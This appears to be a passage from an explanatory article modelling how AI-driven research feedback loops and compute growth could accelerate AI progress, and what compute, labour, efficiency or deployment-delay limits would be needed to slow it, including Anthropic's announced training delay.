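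r · g / (1 − (1−γ) · r)

With r = 1 and a labour share of 0.55, this is 2.2 times g. If compute triples every year, efficiency eventually grows about 11-fold a year, compared with threefold if labour had only tripled along with the chips. The feedback loop multiplies the effect of each additional chip, and the multiplier rises as (1−γ) · r approaches 1. Progress settles at a faster steady rate, but would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

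AI progress could keep accelerating if the growth of compute sped up. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better models raise revenue, revenue pays for more training compute, and more training compute produces better models. This loop can sustain an acceleration without better algorithms. For that to happen, given their figure of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, each additional point would have to raise the money available for chips by more than 15%. AI companies' revenue has tripled each year, but investors still provide most of their budgets, so investors' expectations matter more than current sales.

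A single company can outbid its competitors for chips, but the industry as a whole can't grow faster than the supply. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Eventually the cost of computing would also become large relative to the whole economy, and further growth would depend on AI making the economy grow faster. So the second loop is real, but it probably works over years, while a software loop could work over months.

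### What a deliberate slowdown would have to hold

The research function also suggests how a company or government could slow AI progress down. Suppose AI has increased research labour tenfold, labour and compute have equal weights at the original mix, and λ is 1. Halving the inputs would leave the following shares of the pace:

| Substitution | Halve experiment compute | Halve labour | Halve both |
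|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 86% | 60% | 50% |
| σ = 1 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| σ = 0.67 | 58% | 83% | 50% |

If labour and compute are complements, the best way to slow AI progress is to limit experiments. If they are substitutes, a company with fewer chips for experiments could make up for most of the loss with more AI researchers, so limiting AI labour works better. Nobody knows how easily one can replace the other (σ), so the safest choice is to limit both, which in practice means limiting all the compute a company uses for research.

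Keeping that compute constant would not by itself rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, because the conditions for one already assume fixed compute. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers. To keep AI labour constant, a company would have to halve the inference compute it uses for research each time efficiency doubled. If σ is below 1, a limit on experiment compute would by itself eventually cap the pace of progress, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

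Tadepalli suggests slowing the growth of efficiency instead, since efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. At the central estimate, reducing its return by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But at the top of the estimated range, 2.5, the cut would have to be 60%. Efficiency is also a result of research, so a regulator can't ration it like chips. The regulator would have to restrict the research or delay the use of its findings.

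Slowing one company may not slow the field much either. In an example of Burtsev's model with two similar companies, each company's improvements feed back into its own research with a ratio of 0.6 and into the other's with a ratio of 0.5. Neither would accelerate alone, but together their ratio is 1.1, so improvements compound. Limits on sharing would then matter as well as limits on compute.

Anthropic has tried a narrower approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The 14-day wait would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about 8%.

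Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The research function also suggests a small effect, because the delay holds back the training of one large model while Anthropic's people, its existing AI researchers and its smaller experiments keep improving the algorithms that the model will use.
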